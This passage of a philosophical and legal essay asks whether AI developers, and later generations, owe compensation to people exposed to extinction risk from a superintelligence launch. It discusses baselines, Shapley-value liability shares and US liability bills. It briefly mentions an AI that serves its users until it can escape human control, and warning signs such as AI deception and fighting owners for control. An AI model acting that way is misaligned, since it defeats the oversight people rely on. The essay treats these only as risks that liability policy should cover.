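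If anything, the model overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 60 million, since most people are far from old age. With the real death rate, the best wait in this example is about three years.

The companies might answer that they had no duty to build superintelligence, so nobody can complain that they built it too quickly. But a driver who has no duty to pick up a hitchhiker still has to be sober if he does. If he drives her to the hospital drunk and they arrive safely, he has done her a favour but also put her in needless danger.

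This reply assumes that waiting would have made the launch safer. If safety research was making no progress, the careful launch would have been almost as dangerous as the hasty one, and the survivors' claim on this baseline would be almost nothing. How much the companies owe depends on how much of the danger they could have avoided, which nobody can measure precisely.

People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Several commenters complained that Bostrom gives this possibility too little weight. He agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait, and tests what would happen if death rates fell sharply before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. The possibility matters most for the young. The girl, unlike a man of 80, can probably wait 40 years for ordinary research to slow ageing, so she may be giving up more than the 70 or so years a girl her age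 can expect today.

A company may prefer another baseline, in which its rivals build superintelligence instead. If they would have done so just as soon and just as dangerously, its own work made no difference to the girl. But every company can say this. Suppose two factories each dump enough poison into a lake to kill all the fish. Each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, but the fishermen still lost their living because of what the factories did. It makes more sense to compare the lake with how it would have been if neither factory had polluted it, and the girl's situation with one in which none of the companies took the risk.

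If a company excuses the danger it created by saying that its rivals would have created it anyway, it also gives up its credit for the cures, since the rivals would have produced those too. The company has a better case if it was safer than its rivals. If it built the AI first with a 10% risk of extinction, and its nearest rival would have run a 20% risk, then it improved the girl's chances of survival and has a fair reply to her complaint, though she could still ask why the companies were racing.

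The slower and safer launch seems the best baseline for a compensation claim wherever it was really available. If the choice was between a dangerous launch and none, the right comparison is the world without AI. The rivals' launch may affect how much one company should contribute, but it can't cancel the whole debt.

### People the benefits miss

An average of 1,400 years of life does not benefit someone who gets none of them. Bostrom notes that his probability of extinction could equally stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One commenter pointed out that the simplest model would then also favour killing 97% of people with certainty, as long as the other 3% lived 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, partly because the survivors' long lives do nothing for the dead. Similarly, a cure that reaches London can't compensate people in a village that never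 receives it.

So the companies have to show that each person has gained enough, which is much harder than showing that people have gained on average. The girl's grandfather might survive the launch and die of a stroke a month later. Bostrom points out that new treatments usually go through long trials and then take more time to spread around the world. He is talking about medicine from AI that is not quite general, and superintelligence might deliver treatments much faster. But if its treatments took five years to reach everybody, about 300 million people would die first at today's rate. They would have borne the same risk of extinction as everyone else and received almost nothing for it. If what the companies owe them is like an ordinary debt, it would pass to their heirs.

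Even among people who get the medicine, the gains are uneven. Suppose it adds only 20 years to each person's life. A woman with five years left would then have 25, so she would break even at a risk of 80%. The girl would go from 70 years to 90 and break even at 22%. She also needs more extra years to make up for the same risk. At a 10% risk, she loses 7 expected years and would need 7.8 more years if she survives. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. The girl is poor, but she also has more to lose because she is young.

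Some survivors might wish that nobody had built superintelligence. A commenter on the paper worried about a near miss in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others replied that the powerful would have no economic use for servants because machines could do the work, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't rule out cruelty or neglect. The benefits of AI could hardly have compensated people in that position already.

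Companies could usually compensate the people they had missed by giving them the benefits others already have. If the girl's village lacks a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, sending it would more than cover her 7.8. This might cost a great deal in 2030 and almost nothing in 2040, but it would not require the resources of a star in either year.

### Gold from the sky

According to the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, someone who harms a person can still owe them compensation even if they also give that person a benefit large enough to make up for the harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a set of teaching notes, explains her best-known example. A man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of an island, but can do so only by dropping gold ingots on them from the air. Most of the islanders are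 delighted. One ingot hits a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. He keeps the gold, which he wouldn't have got if it had missed him, and he may well be better off overall. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy still owes him damages for the arm.

Shiffrin contrasts Wealthy with a rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of the water. The rescuer owes nothing, because he caused a small harm to prevent a greater one, whereas Wealthy caused a harm to give people something extra. She argues that it is generally acceptable to harm someone without their consent to prevent a greater harm to them, but not to give them an extra benefit. She doesn't think harms and benefits lie on a single scale where enough of one cancels the other.

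The example suggests dividing the benefits of AI into two kinds. Medicine that stops people from dying is like the rescue, while private galaxies are like the gold. Bostrom's surgery analogy is about the first kind. If Shiffrin is right, the companies could cite the medicine, but not the galaxies, as a reason they owe nothing.

Even the medicine gives them only a partial defence. A rescuer has no excuse for breaking a drowning man's arm if he could easily have grabbed the man's coat, so the defence again depends on whether a safer launch was possible. A drowning man also has no time to discuss his rescue. Doctors may operate on an unconscious stranger to save his life, but not on a conscious patient who refuses, and humanity is like the conscious patient because it can be asked. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent, and criticises Bostrom for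 saying nothing about consent.

There are reasons to doubt Shiffrin's view. The MIT notes point out that people might care more about harms than about equal benefits even if both lie on one scale, in which case a big enough benefit could still outweigh a broken arm. Her argument also implies that nearly all children could claim damages from their parents, who gave them the benefit of life along with its pains without their consent. Shiffrin accepts this, but many people will be more confident that it is false than that Unlucky should get his money.

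The example also fits the girl imperfectly, since nothing has hit her. She is more like an islander who becomes rich when an ingot lands beside her. One objection in the notes is that Wealthy might have killed somebody, and that running this risk would deserve condemnation even if nobody got hurt. That seems right, but it would be odd for her to pick up the gold and then demand a further payment because it had nearly hit her. An islander who faced the same danger and got no gold has a much better complaint, and he is like someone who lives through the AI transition but is shut out of its benefits.

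### When a court would subtract the benefit

Courts face a version of this problem when a wrongdoer has also helped the victim. *Offsetting Benefits*, a law article, describes a rule that courts should subtract a benefit from the damages when it affects the same "interest" as the harm. Suppose the organiser of a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that uses new investors' money to pay earlier ones, takes $10,000 from a woman and sends her $2,000 in fake profits. It makes sense to subtract the $2,000 because the harm and the benefit are both financial. The article also says that lawyers widely regard the rules in this area as a mess.

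Applied to AI, the rule divides benefits in much the same way as Shiffrin's example. The companies endangered the girl's life, so they could subtract extra years of life from what they owe her, but not a television or a galaxy that she happened to receive. A wrongdoer can still pay money for endangering someone's life, just as courts order people to pay money for broken arms, but he can't count the victim's good luck as his payment.

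The law also seldom lets people recover payment for a benefit they voluntarily gave someone without that person's consent, as Porat (2009) notes in *Private Production of Public Goods*. If a man repaints his neighbour's house while she is on holiday, she normally owes him nothing, even if she likes the colour. An AI company likewise couldn't charge the girl for a cure she never ordered. Subtracting the cure's price from a debt the company owes her is easier on her, because she doesn't have to find any money, but it leaves her poorer by the same amount.

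Porat would change the law so that people sometimes have to pay for such benefits, to encourage private companies to produce things that help everyone. Under that rule, AI companies would have a stronger case for setting the benefits against the risk. In return, they would have to pay for the dangers they create.

### One payment for two debts

A cure, however valuable, can't compensate the girl for the danger if she had already paid for the cure or had a separate right to it. An employer who injures a worker can't count her wages as compensation, because he owed her those wages for her work. If the girl's family buys a treatment at the market price, the company has already been paid, so it can perhaps claim credit for the difference between what the treatment is worth to her and what it cost, but not for its full value.

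The same problem arises with benefits that everyone should have. Suppose justice requires that people get basic medicine and a decent income simply because they need them. The girl would have a right to both even if the transition had been safe. If her government gives her $40,000 a year on those grounds and calls it payment for the risk, she has only what she would have had without any danger. To pay her for the risk as well, it would have to give her more.

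This argument is strong only if a safe transition was possible. If the medicine could not have been developed without the danger, there was no safer world in which she could have enjoyed her rights to it. One treatment could then both meet her need and leave her no worse off than if nobody had built superintelligence. A single act can satisfy two obligations when each requires only a certain result. For example, giving a hungry guest a meal can fulfill both a promise to feed the guest and a duty to feed the hungry.

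The girl's strongest remaining claim is to the price she could have charged if somebody had asked her permission. The benefits of AI lower the least she would accept, possibly to nothing. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, a person with 40 years left to live gains 1,220 expected years from a launch with a 10% risk of extinction, and so might agree to it for free. But people often charge for things they would have given away. A farmer whose land will double in value when a railway crosses it can still ask the railway company for rent, and the company can't build first and tell him that the higher value is his payment.

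But the farmer also loses if the railway goes elsewhere, so his position is weaker than it looks. Likewise, if the girl held out for 120 million stars and the companies walked away, she would lose the 1,400 years as well as the stars, so she might have to settle for much less.

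## Who imposed the risk and what they could pay with

The girl in Azerbaijan may be able to claim compensation for the danger she faced, but she has to claim it from somebody. If a ship's captain leaves harbour so recklessly that he nearly sinks every fishing boat in it, then discovers an uninhabited island, the fishermen have a complaint against him, and perhaps against the merchants who paid for his voyage. But that complaint doesn't make the island theirs. If other people also have a claim to the island, the captain can't compensate the fishermen by giving it to them.

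The same objection applies to cosmic resources. If the girl's claim is for compensation, the people who imposed the risk have to pay it from what they own. Nobody owns the stars, so it isn't obvious how a debt owed by a few AI companies could give her a right to a galaxy.

### Who helped create the danger

The developers are the most obvious debtors, because they build the systems and decide how much testing to do before the next one. They can hardly claim ignorance of the danger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the risk at 10% to 25%, and that industry leaders have publicly called reducing extinction risk a global priority.

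Each developer could have stopped its own work but not its rivals'. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who says he dragged his feet on AI for years until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". But a company that can't end a race alone can still ask governments to end it for everyone, so its lobbying matters. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than a rival proposal and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. If that is right, Anthropic has less of an excuse for staying in the race.

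Investors supplied the money, and the early ones probably mattered most. In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment* model, one critic described turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion to avoid adding to the risk. Somebody replied that one person's money was trivial beside the company's other funding. Another commenter answered that early money is harder to replace, and that investment from people known for worrying about safety would also have helped the company recruit. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds a few technology shares is in a different position, since she probably never chose them. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested, so a court could wipe out the value of their shares but couldn't take their other property.

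Staff vary just as much. A founder directs the company, while an engineer who joined last year can only resign and be replaced. If enough engineers left together, the work would slow down, but no single engineer can arrange that. Some staff joined to make the systems safer and may have reduced the girl's risk, so it would be strange to demand compensation from them.

Although chip makers don't build the AI, a big one could slow the whole race in a way that no single developer can, because every leading developer needs advanced chips and very few companies can make them. Its defence is that the same chips also run weather forecasts and medical research, and that it can't know what each customer will do with them. Lawmakers have little patience with that defence in other matters. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes December hearings at which members of Congress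 questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that reached China through one of the company's customers. Huang said he hadn't known, and one congressman accused him of "very willful blindness".

Governments had the most power to stop the danger. The United States and China together could probably have stopped nearly every serious developer, and their officials have heard the same warnings as everyone else. Permitting a risk may be less bad than creating it, but a government that urges its companies to win a race does more than permit it. Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, points out in *The limits of liability* that the law shields many governments from lawsuits by default, and that officials respond more to political than to financial pressure. If the US government did pay, the money would come from American taxpayers, including the many who told pollsters that they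 opposed building superintelligence.

Paying users are the hardest to blame. Weil observes that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI while other people bear most of the risk, and subscriptions help fund the next model. But someone who subscribes for help with a tax return can't foresee much about extinction, and cancelling her subscription would change nothing.

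Dividing the debt by spending alone would also leave ordinary customers owing large sums. If investors and customers together spend $10 trillion on AI, and a 10% risk of extinction is priced crudely by multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, the debt is $11.6 quadrillion, or about $1,160 for every dollar spent. A customer who paid $20 a month for five years would owe another $1.4 million, almost exactly what she could claim for the risk to her own life. It seems fairer to give more weight to what people knew and could have prevented, which would assign developers and the governments of the leading countries much larger shares than everyone else.

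### Dividing the debt

Each developer can say that the others would have gone ahead anyway. Behind this excuse is a method of dividing responsibility, which charges each company only for the difference it made given what its rivals were doing. The trouble is that the charges don't add up. Imagine one careful developer and one reckless one:

- If only the careful developer builds superintelligence, the risk of extinction is 2%.
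- If only the reckless developer builds it, the risk is 10%.
- If both try, they race and cut corners, and the risk is 16%.

Given that its rival is going ahead, the careful developer adds 6 percentage points of risk and the reckless one adds 14. If each paid for the risk it added, together they would pay for 20 points when the total was only 16. But if each would have created the full 16% alone, neither would pay anything, because neither added to the risk the other would have created anyway, as with the two factories that poisoned the same lake.

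Economists can divide the risk using the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which gives shares that always add up to the total. The developers are treated as joining one at a time, and each one's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order. The careful developer adds 2 percentage points if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its share is 4. The reckless one adds 10 or 14, so its share is 12. If either would have created the full 16% alone, whichever joins first adds 16 points and the other adds none, so each is responsible for 8, even though its rival would have gone ahead anyway.

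Nobody could calculate these shares exactly, because that would require knowing how dangerous the world would have been with each possible set of developers. Courts would also struggle with the part of the risk that comes from racing. Weil gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its model, which helps slower companies catch up and so pushes the leaders to hurry. He thinks the link between the publication and any later disaster is too remote for liability.

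Lawyers therefore tend to prefer simpler rules. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill under which developers, distributors and deployers (companies that put a developer's AI to use) could be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the whole sum from any one of them, and their final shares would depend on how much each had contributed to the harm. Another of the institute's model bills makes only the leading developers liable for catastrophic harm, and exempts deployers, infrastructure providers and end users. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar rule, taken from nuclear power. It argues that developers can avoid the danger most cheaply, and that having one party to sue reduces lawsuits and keeps insurance affordable.

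Charging only the developers would be easier for the girl, who could never track down thousands of investors. Most of the others would still lose money, because the developers' shares would fall, their customers would face higher prices, and their chip suppliers would probably sell less. Only governments would lose nothing, and a lawsuit is a poor way to make them pay.

Nearly all these people face the same risk as the girl, but that doesn't reduce what they owe. An engineer who helps build a superintelligence will die with everyone else if it goes wrong, and he may feel he owes less because he shares the danger. But a drunk driver owes his passengers no less for being in the car too. His presence doesn't make them any safer, though it suggests he is foolish rather than malicious, which may affect how harshly people judge him.

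Two rival founders who have endangered each other about equally may owe each other nothing, but the girl has endangered nobody. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* quotes the legal scholar Anat Lior on a "disproportionate, excessive risk of harm, relative to the victim's risk-creating activity", and the risk a superintelligence company imposes on a village child is an especially clear case. The founders owe her as much as they would if they were not at risk themselves.

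### A debtor that cannot pay

Even if everybody agreed on the shares, developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. For scale, Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that the covid pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the damages that insurers could mostly or wholly cover at around $20 billion, or $2.44 for each person alive. Victims bear whatever the company and its insurers can't pay, and after an extinction there could be no lawsuit (Weil, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*).

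Weil's solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is to collect the money earlier. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil would let courts award them when an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been part of a disaster, and base the amount on the disaster that didn't happen.

Suppose a developer runs a one-in-a-million risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $10 million. The same fault also creates a 1-in-100 chance of a $5 million accident. If the accident happens, a court orders the developer to pay the $5 million plus $1 billion in punitive damages. A 1-in-100 chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million, so the developer faces the full expected cost of the disaster while it still has money to pay.

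The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a formula with a similar purpose, *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*. *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *F* greater than 1. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as the AI deceiving people on purpose, improving itself or fighting its owners for control. With *M* at $1 million, *F* at 5 and $9 million of harm, the damages would be $1.25 billion for three warning signs and $3.9 trillion for all eight.

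Weil's proposal goes beyond current American law, which allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. No court has based them on injuries that never happened. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such damages may violate the constitutional right to due process, that small accidents linked to the large risks might be hard to find, and that developers would get only a vague signal about what to fix. Some large risks may also come with no small accident at all. The Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. Weil accepts that his proposal wouldn't work against a danger that gives no warning.

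The sums are also too large to pay when the disaster is extinction. At $14.2 million a life, the deaths of everyone alive would cost $116 quadrillion. Even if a warning accident had a 50% chance of happening, a $1 trillion award would cover an extinction risk of only about 1 in 230,000.

None of this money would reach the girl anyway. The victims of the small accident would get it, and Weil suggests putting part of it into an AI safety fund. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a risk-based fee. That fee comes closer to the price the girl could have charged, but the money would go back to the industry for research on reducing the risk. A government collecting such fees could send some of them to the people in danger.

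Friedman proposes making the leading AI developers cover any damages that one of them can't pay. If one causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion, the others split the remaining $300 billion according to how risky each one is. A company that accounts for a fifth of their combined riskiness would pay $60 billion. Friedman would estimate riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

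This would help the survivors of a catastrophe like a pandemic, but Weil doubts that joint liability achieves much more. He thinks it raises the largest harm that companies can pay for by less than a factor of ten, and it is no help after an extinction. Friedman's formula may still be useful to the girl. It assigns shares before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to prove which company's AI would have killed her. It is a rough measure, though, because a careful company with a huge data centre might pay more than a reckless company with a small data centre.

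### The bills before Congress

Ordinary American liability law almost certainly covers some harms from advanced AI already, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members of Congress have proposed extending it, but none of their proposals has become law yet. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

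The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, the hospital could presumably sue the developer. The draft would also let the government block the release of a dangerous model. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and said that states could adopt stronger rules.

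Two other proposals deal with lawsuits more directly. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Developers could then face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability, which doesn't require the victim to prove carelessness. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill would apply even to harm that happened before it became law, and that this raises questions of fairness.

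By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

The girl would gain little from any of these proposals after a successful transition. The new rights to sue are for people an AI has harmed, and she is unharmed. Civil penalties can be imposed without any harm, but they normally go to the government that collects them. Making the companies pay her for the risk would require a different kind of law.

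### Paying in galaxies

The developers and their investors could pay with the companies they own. If the companies were worth $10 trillion today and gave everything away, each living person would get about $1,220. But the companies could be worth far more if the transition goes well. Under the logarithmic utility function that matches Americans' choices, doubling a survivor's consumption would slightly more than compensate her for a 10% risk. Doubling everyone's consumption would cost at most $120 trillion a year, or 2% of the $6 quadrillion economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine. Companies that earned 5% of that economy could pay this and keep more than half their earnings, without giving up any cosmic resources.

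Unclaimed galaxies are different, because a developer that hands one over gives up nothing of its own. The loss falls on whoever would otherwise have had it. Suppose that, without compensation for risk, people now alive would get a tenth of 10^18 stars, or about 12 million each, and people born later would get the rest. If the living then take a second tenth as compensation, all of it comes from the share of people born later, who endangered nobody. The founders of the AI companies lose nothing and receive another 12 million stars each, since they lived through the danger too.

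Defenders of the girl's claim can reply that the developers may later acquire large regions of space, either because their spacecraft arrive first or because a future government sells them the rights. If they gained those regions by endangering everyone, a court could order them to surrender the regions, and the payment would then come from the people who imposed the risk.

But this reply works only if the developers came to own the stars. If the captain in the harbour just plants a flag on the island, a court can make him leave, but the island then belongs to nobody, not to the fishermen. The court can give them the island to settle his debt only if he acquired it fairly. So anyone who wants developers to compensate people with galaxies has to accept that developers can own galaxies, which many supporters of the girl's claim would rather deny. They could accept limited ownership. If some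 future law gave the companies rightful ownership of 1% of the reachable stars, and a court then divided all of it equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 1.2 million stars.

Under Bostrom's *Open Global Investment* model, people around the world could buy shares in AI companies. The dispute is about whether those who raised the risk of extinction should keep their gains. A critic who had refused to invest in Anthropic found it "hard to stomach" that the model would legitimise a huge fortune, or extra ownership of the universe, for founders and early investors who had made extinction more likely. If they sold their shares to the public, they would still profit, and the girl's family would be paying the people who had endangered her.

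Bostrom answered that investors had put in time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, so long as the rates didn't come close to 100%.

The presumption is reasonable, but it protects only what people own after paying their debts. If the developers owed the girl something from the moment they put her in danger, collecting it later wouldn't be confiscation. But a tax is a clumsy way to collect that debt, because a founder who made a trillion dollars from harmless medicines would pay the same rate as one who had risked everyone's life. The money would also go to the founder's own government, which might never send any of it to Azerbaijan.

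Giving people shares would be more direct. Another commenter suggested diluting the existing owners, which a company could do by doubling its number of shares and giving the new ones to everyone alive. The old owners would keep half the company and everyone together would hold the other half. The girl would then share in whatever the company rightfully came to own. If that was only factories and data centres, she would get a small part of those. If all the companies did the same and together came to own 1% of the reachable stars, her part would be about 600,000 stars, and nobody outside the companies would have given up anything to provide them.

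## Whether future generations owe those who bore the risk

If the girl in Azerbaijan receives stars that no company owns, people born later will have fewer. They never endangered her, so they can't owe her anything for wrongdoing. But they will inherit whatever the AI transition makes possible without having faced the danger. Anyone who thinks they owe her something for this has to explain how people can be born with an obligation to someone they never met.

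### The neighbour's hedge

One explanation is the beneficiary-pays principle, under which people who innocently benefit from a wrong can owe something to its victims. Philosophers have used it to argue for reparations for colonialism and for making rich countries pay more towards climate change. Butt's *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* defends it with a story about a hedge. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, so the topiarist cuts the hedge next door instead. The man who lives there had wanted the same thing and had written to the same topiarist offering £1,000, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home from holiday, admires the hedge, and answers the door with the cash in his hand, expecting the topiarist. Instead, he finds his neighbour, who explains what happened and asks for the money.

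Butt thinks the man should give her the £1,000, although he did nothing wrong and never asked for her help. If he refused, he would be taking advantage of the trick. It would be like telling a child that a bully was wrong to throw the child's ball over your fence, and then keeping the ball. Audiences disagree about the hedge case, and some people think paying would be generous but not obligatory. Butt suspects that many of them are really worried about forcing the man to pay. He can deserve blame for keeping the money even if no court should make him hand it over.

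This distinction matters for the girl because people who don't exist yet can't choose to compensate her. Anyone who reserves stars for her now is taking them from those people by force. Butt is wary of legal enforcement, mainly because outsiders can't tell how much a person values a benefit, and another man might have hated peacocks. He thinks this is less of a problem for large groups, since few people would deny that a country gains from a longer life expectancy. Later generations will be a very large group, and most of them would probably be glad to have the stars.

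Even so, the debt would be small. In Butt's view, beneficiaries normally have to pay only when the wrongdoer can't, and only until the victim is no longer worse off because of the wrong. If the peacock wins a £50,000 prize, the neighbour can still ask for only £1,000. So the principle may give the girl someone to claim compensation from, but it doesn't entitle her to a share of the gains.

Suppose the AI companies paid nothing and later people had to provide all the compensation. By the earlier logarithmic estimate, doubling everyone's consumption would be enough to compensate them for a 10% risk of extinction. If consumption rises in proportion to energy use, this would take about as much extra power as humanity uses now. That is one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, so later people could provide this without giving up any other star.

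### Whether the stars came from the danger

Even this small debt requires that somebody wronged the girl and that later people benefited from the wrong. If an act can wrong people without harming them, taking a serious and avoidable risk with her life plausibly wronged her. AI developers know about the risk, but even ignorance wouldn't necessarily cancel the debt. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, imagine two villages on a river, neither of which knows that the fish can run out. The upstream village catches and stores so many that the downstream village goes hungry. Nobody is to blame, but the upstream villagers still ought to share their store, and so would anyone who had inherited it.

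The link between the wrong and the stars is much weaker. Most of the reasons Barry and Kirby collect for the beneficiary-pays principle don't fit the girl's case well. Robert Goodin compares keeping the proceeds of a wrong to keeping property that once changed hands in violation of somebody's rights. Barry and Kirby add a comparison with money paid to the wrong person by mistake, which the recipient has to give back. But nobody took any stars from the girl or sent hers to someone else. Other philosophers think that keeping the benefit of a wrong prolongs the harm, as the man with the peacock would prolong his neighbour's loss. But a later person who keeps a galaxy doesn't prolong a danger that is already over. The principle also appeals to writers on climate change because it can assign costs when nobody can trace the damage to a particular driver, but this reason applies less to AI, where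 it is fairly clear who created the risk.

*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström 2017) uses an example from Carl Knight to set out another objection, a general one. A dying wrongdoer harms one person and thereby benefits another, who is innocent. A third person is just as badly off as the victim, but a natural event is the cause. It seems unfair for the beneficiary to help the victim first merely because the same act affected them both. The objection is stronger in the girl's case, since she may be rich by the time anyone pays her. Suppose a later civilisation could send some spare energy either to her or to a settlement that an exploding star had ruined. It would be hard to justify choosing her on the ground that she had once been in danger, since the danger left her unhurt.

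Duus-Otterström has two replies. One is that giving the benefit to the victim can stop an unjust plan from succeeding. *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* (Duus-Otterström 2024) gives an example in which Andrew spreads a rumour about rats in Betty's café so that her customers will go to Clare's. Dave's café also gains customers, because lightning has made a tree outside it beautiful. Clare and Dave have both been lucky, but only Clare can defeat Andrew's plan, by passing her extra income to Betty. This reply doesn't apply to AI, because Andrew needed Betty to lose her customers, whereas AI developers would presumably be happy to get the same system without endangering anyone.

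His other reply is that resources should go where they would have gone without the injustice, even if nobody owned them. He borrows an example in which Polly bribes a selection committee to reject Adam, the best candidate, and Sam gets the job. Sam knows nothing about the bribe, and his next-best job would have paid 20% less. The extra pay was never Adam's property, but it would have gone to him, so Sam has a special reason to give it to Adam rather than anyone else.

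To apply this test to the stars, suppose the wrong was launching superintelligence ten years before it was safe. Waiting would have put about two billion stars out of reach, so later people gained only those stars from the early launch. The girl would not have had them if the launch had waited, because nobody would have. If a safe launch was never going to be possible, every star depended on the risk. But the girl would have had no stars without the risk, so there is still nothing to return to her.

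Goodin thinks people should give up the proceeds of a wrong even when there is no victim to repay, and put them into society's general pool. In a civilisation that lasts billions of years, nearly everyone entitled to draw on that pool would belong to a future generation.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Everyone grows from one particular egg and sperm, so anything that changes whom people meet, or when they have children, changes who is born. Without superintelligence, or with a launch ten years later, people would lead different lives, and within a few generations the world would contain entirely different people. The non-identity problem arises because we normally think a person benefits from an event if she is better off than she would have been without it. Someone born in 2200 can't be better off than she would have been without the AI transition, because without it she would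 never have existed.

Simon Caney has raised this problem for climate change, arguing that industrialisation can't have made people now alive better off, since they would not exist without it. If he is right, and existence can't itself be a benefit, then later people don't benefit from the AI transition in the ordinary sense. They would therefore owe nothing under the beneficiary-pays principle, however many resources they had.

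Barry and Kirby reply that whether people are better off than they would otherwise have been can't be the only test of whether they benefited. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa argued that they would have done better without apartheid. Even if that was true, they still profited from apartheid, and it seems right to ask them to contribute to repairing the harm. Barry and Kirby suggest that people also benefit when something causes them to be in a good state, such as being alive or comfortable, whatever would have happened otherwise. On this view, both existing and having a galaxy can count as benefits.

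Existence alone doesn't seem to create a debt to the girl, though if it did, later people might owe her almost everything. Suppose a drunk driver hits a cyclist and a pedestrian. The cyclist marries the nurse who treats him, and they have a daughter. She would never have been born without the crash, and she may love her life, yet few people would think that she owes the pedestrian compensation. Barry and Kirby have a better argument, based on what people receive on top of existence. If a woman has both her life and her fortune because of a past wrong, she can hardly insist on keeping the whole fortune. The girl may therefore have a claim on later people's galaxies, but under Butt's limit they would have to compensate her only for what she had lost.

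Other ways around the problem give her even less. Butt proposes comparing the real world with one in which the same people exist and everyone has treated everyone else justly. Such a world is wildly improbable but possible. In it, the companies launch carefully, and the person born in 2200 has nearly as many stars as she has in reality, so she has gained very little from the wrong. Holly Lawford-Smith would instead compare who holds what, without asking whether the same people exist. That method first requires knowing how many stars the person born in 2200 would hold if everything had gone as it should, which is what people disagree about.

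### Benefits nobody asked for

People can owe something for benefits they enjoy through others' sacrifices, even if nobody has done wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint project have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. If a village stops watering its lawns in a drought, a man who waters his at night exploits his neighbors' restraint. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which binds people only if the scheme is just and they have accepted its benefits. Future generations would enjoy the gains from the AI transition without having borne any of its risk, which looks like free riding.

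Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people can't put others in debt simply by giving them things. In his example, a man's neighbours set up a public address system, and each of them spends one day a year running it, playing records and telling amusing stories. The man has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed listening. Nozick thinks he doesn't have to give up a day when his turn comes, because he never agreed to the arrangement and might prefer the day to the entertainment.

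A contractor once repaired the philosopher David Hume's house without his consent and then charged him. Hume protested that if he had to pay, tradesmen could repair any house they liked in Edinburgh and bill the owner. Butt agrees that nobody should have a legal duty to pay in such cases, but he isn't sure that refusing is always innocent. He imagines Girl Guides who clear up a park and then leave notes asking the neighbours for donations towards a camping trip. A neighbour who loves the tidy park and gives nothing may be doing something slightly wrong.

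Later people will have even less choice than the man at his window, since they will be born into a world the transition has already changed. Defenders of fair play sometimes answer that consent matters less for things nearly everyone needs, such as protection from invasion. That answer would apply to humanity's survival but not to a private galaxy.

A more basic weakness of the claim is that the girl took part in no joint project. The Girl Guides tidied the park and Nozick's neighbours gave up their days, but she followed no rules and held nothing back for anyone's sake. She was only exposed to a risk that other people took. If later people owe anything on grounds of fair play, they owe it to those whose efforts or restraint got humanity through the danger.

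### Taking payment from people not yet born

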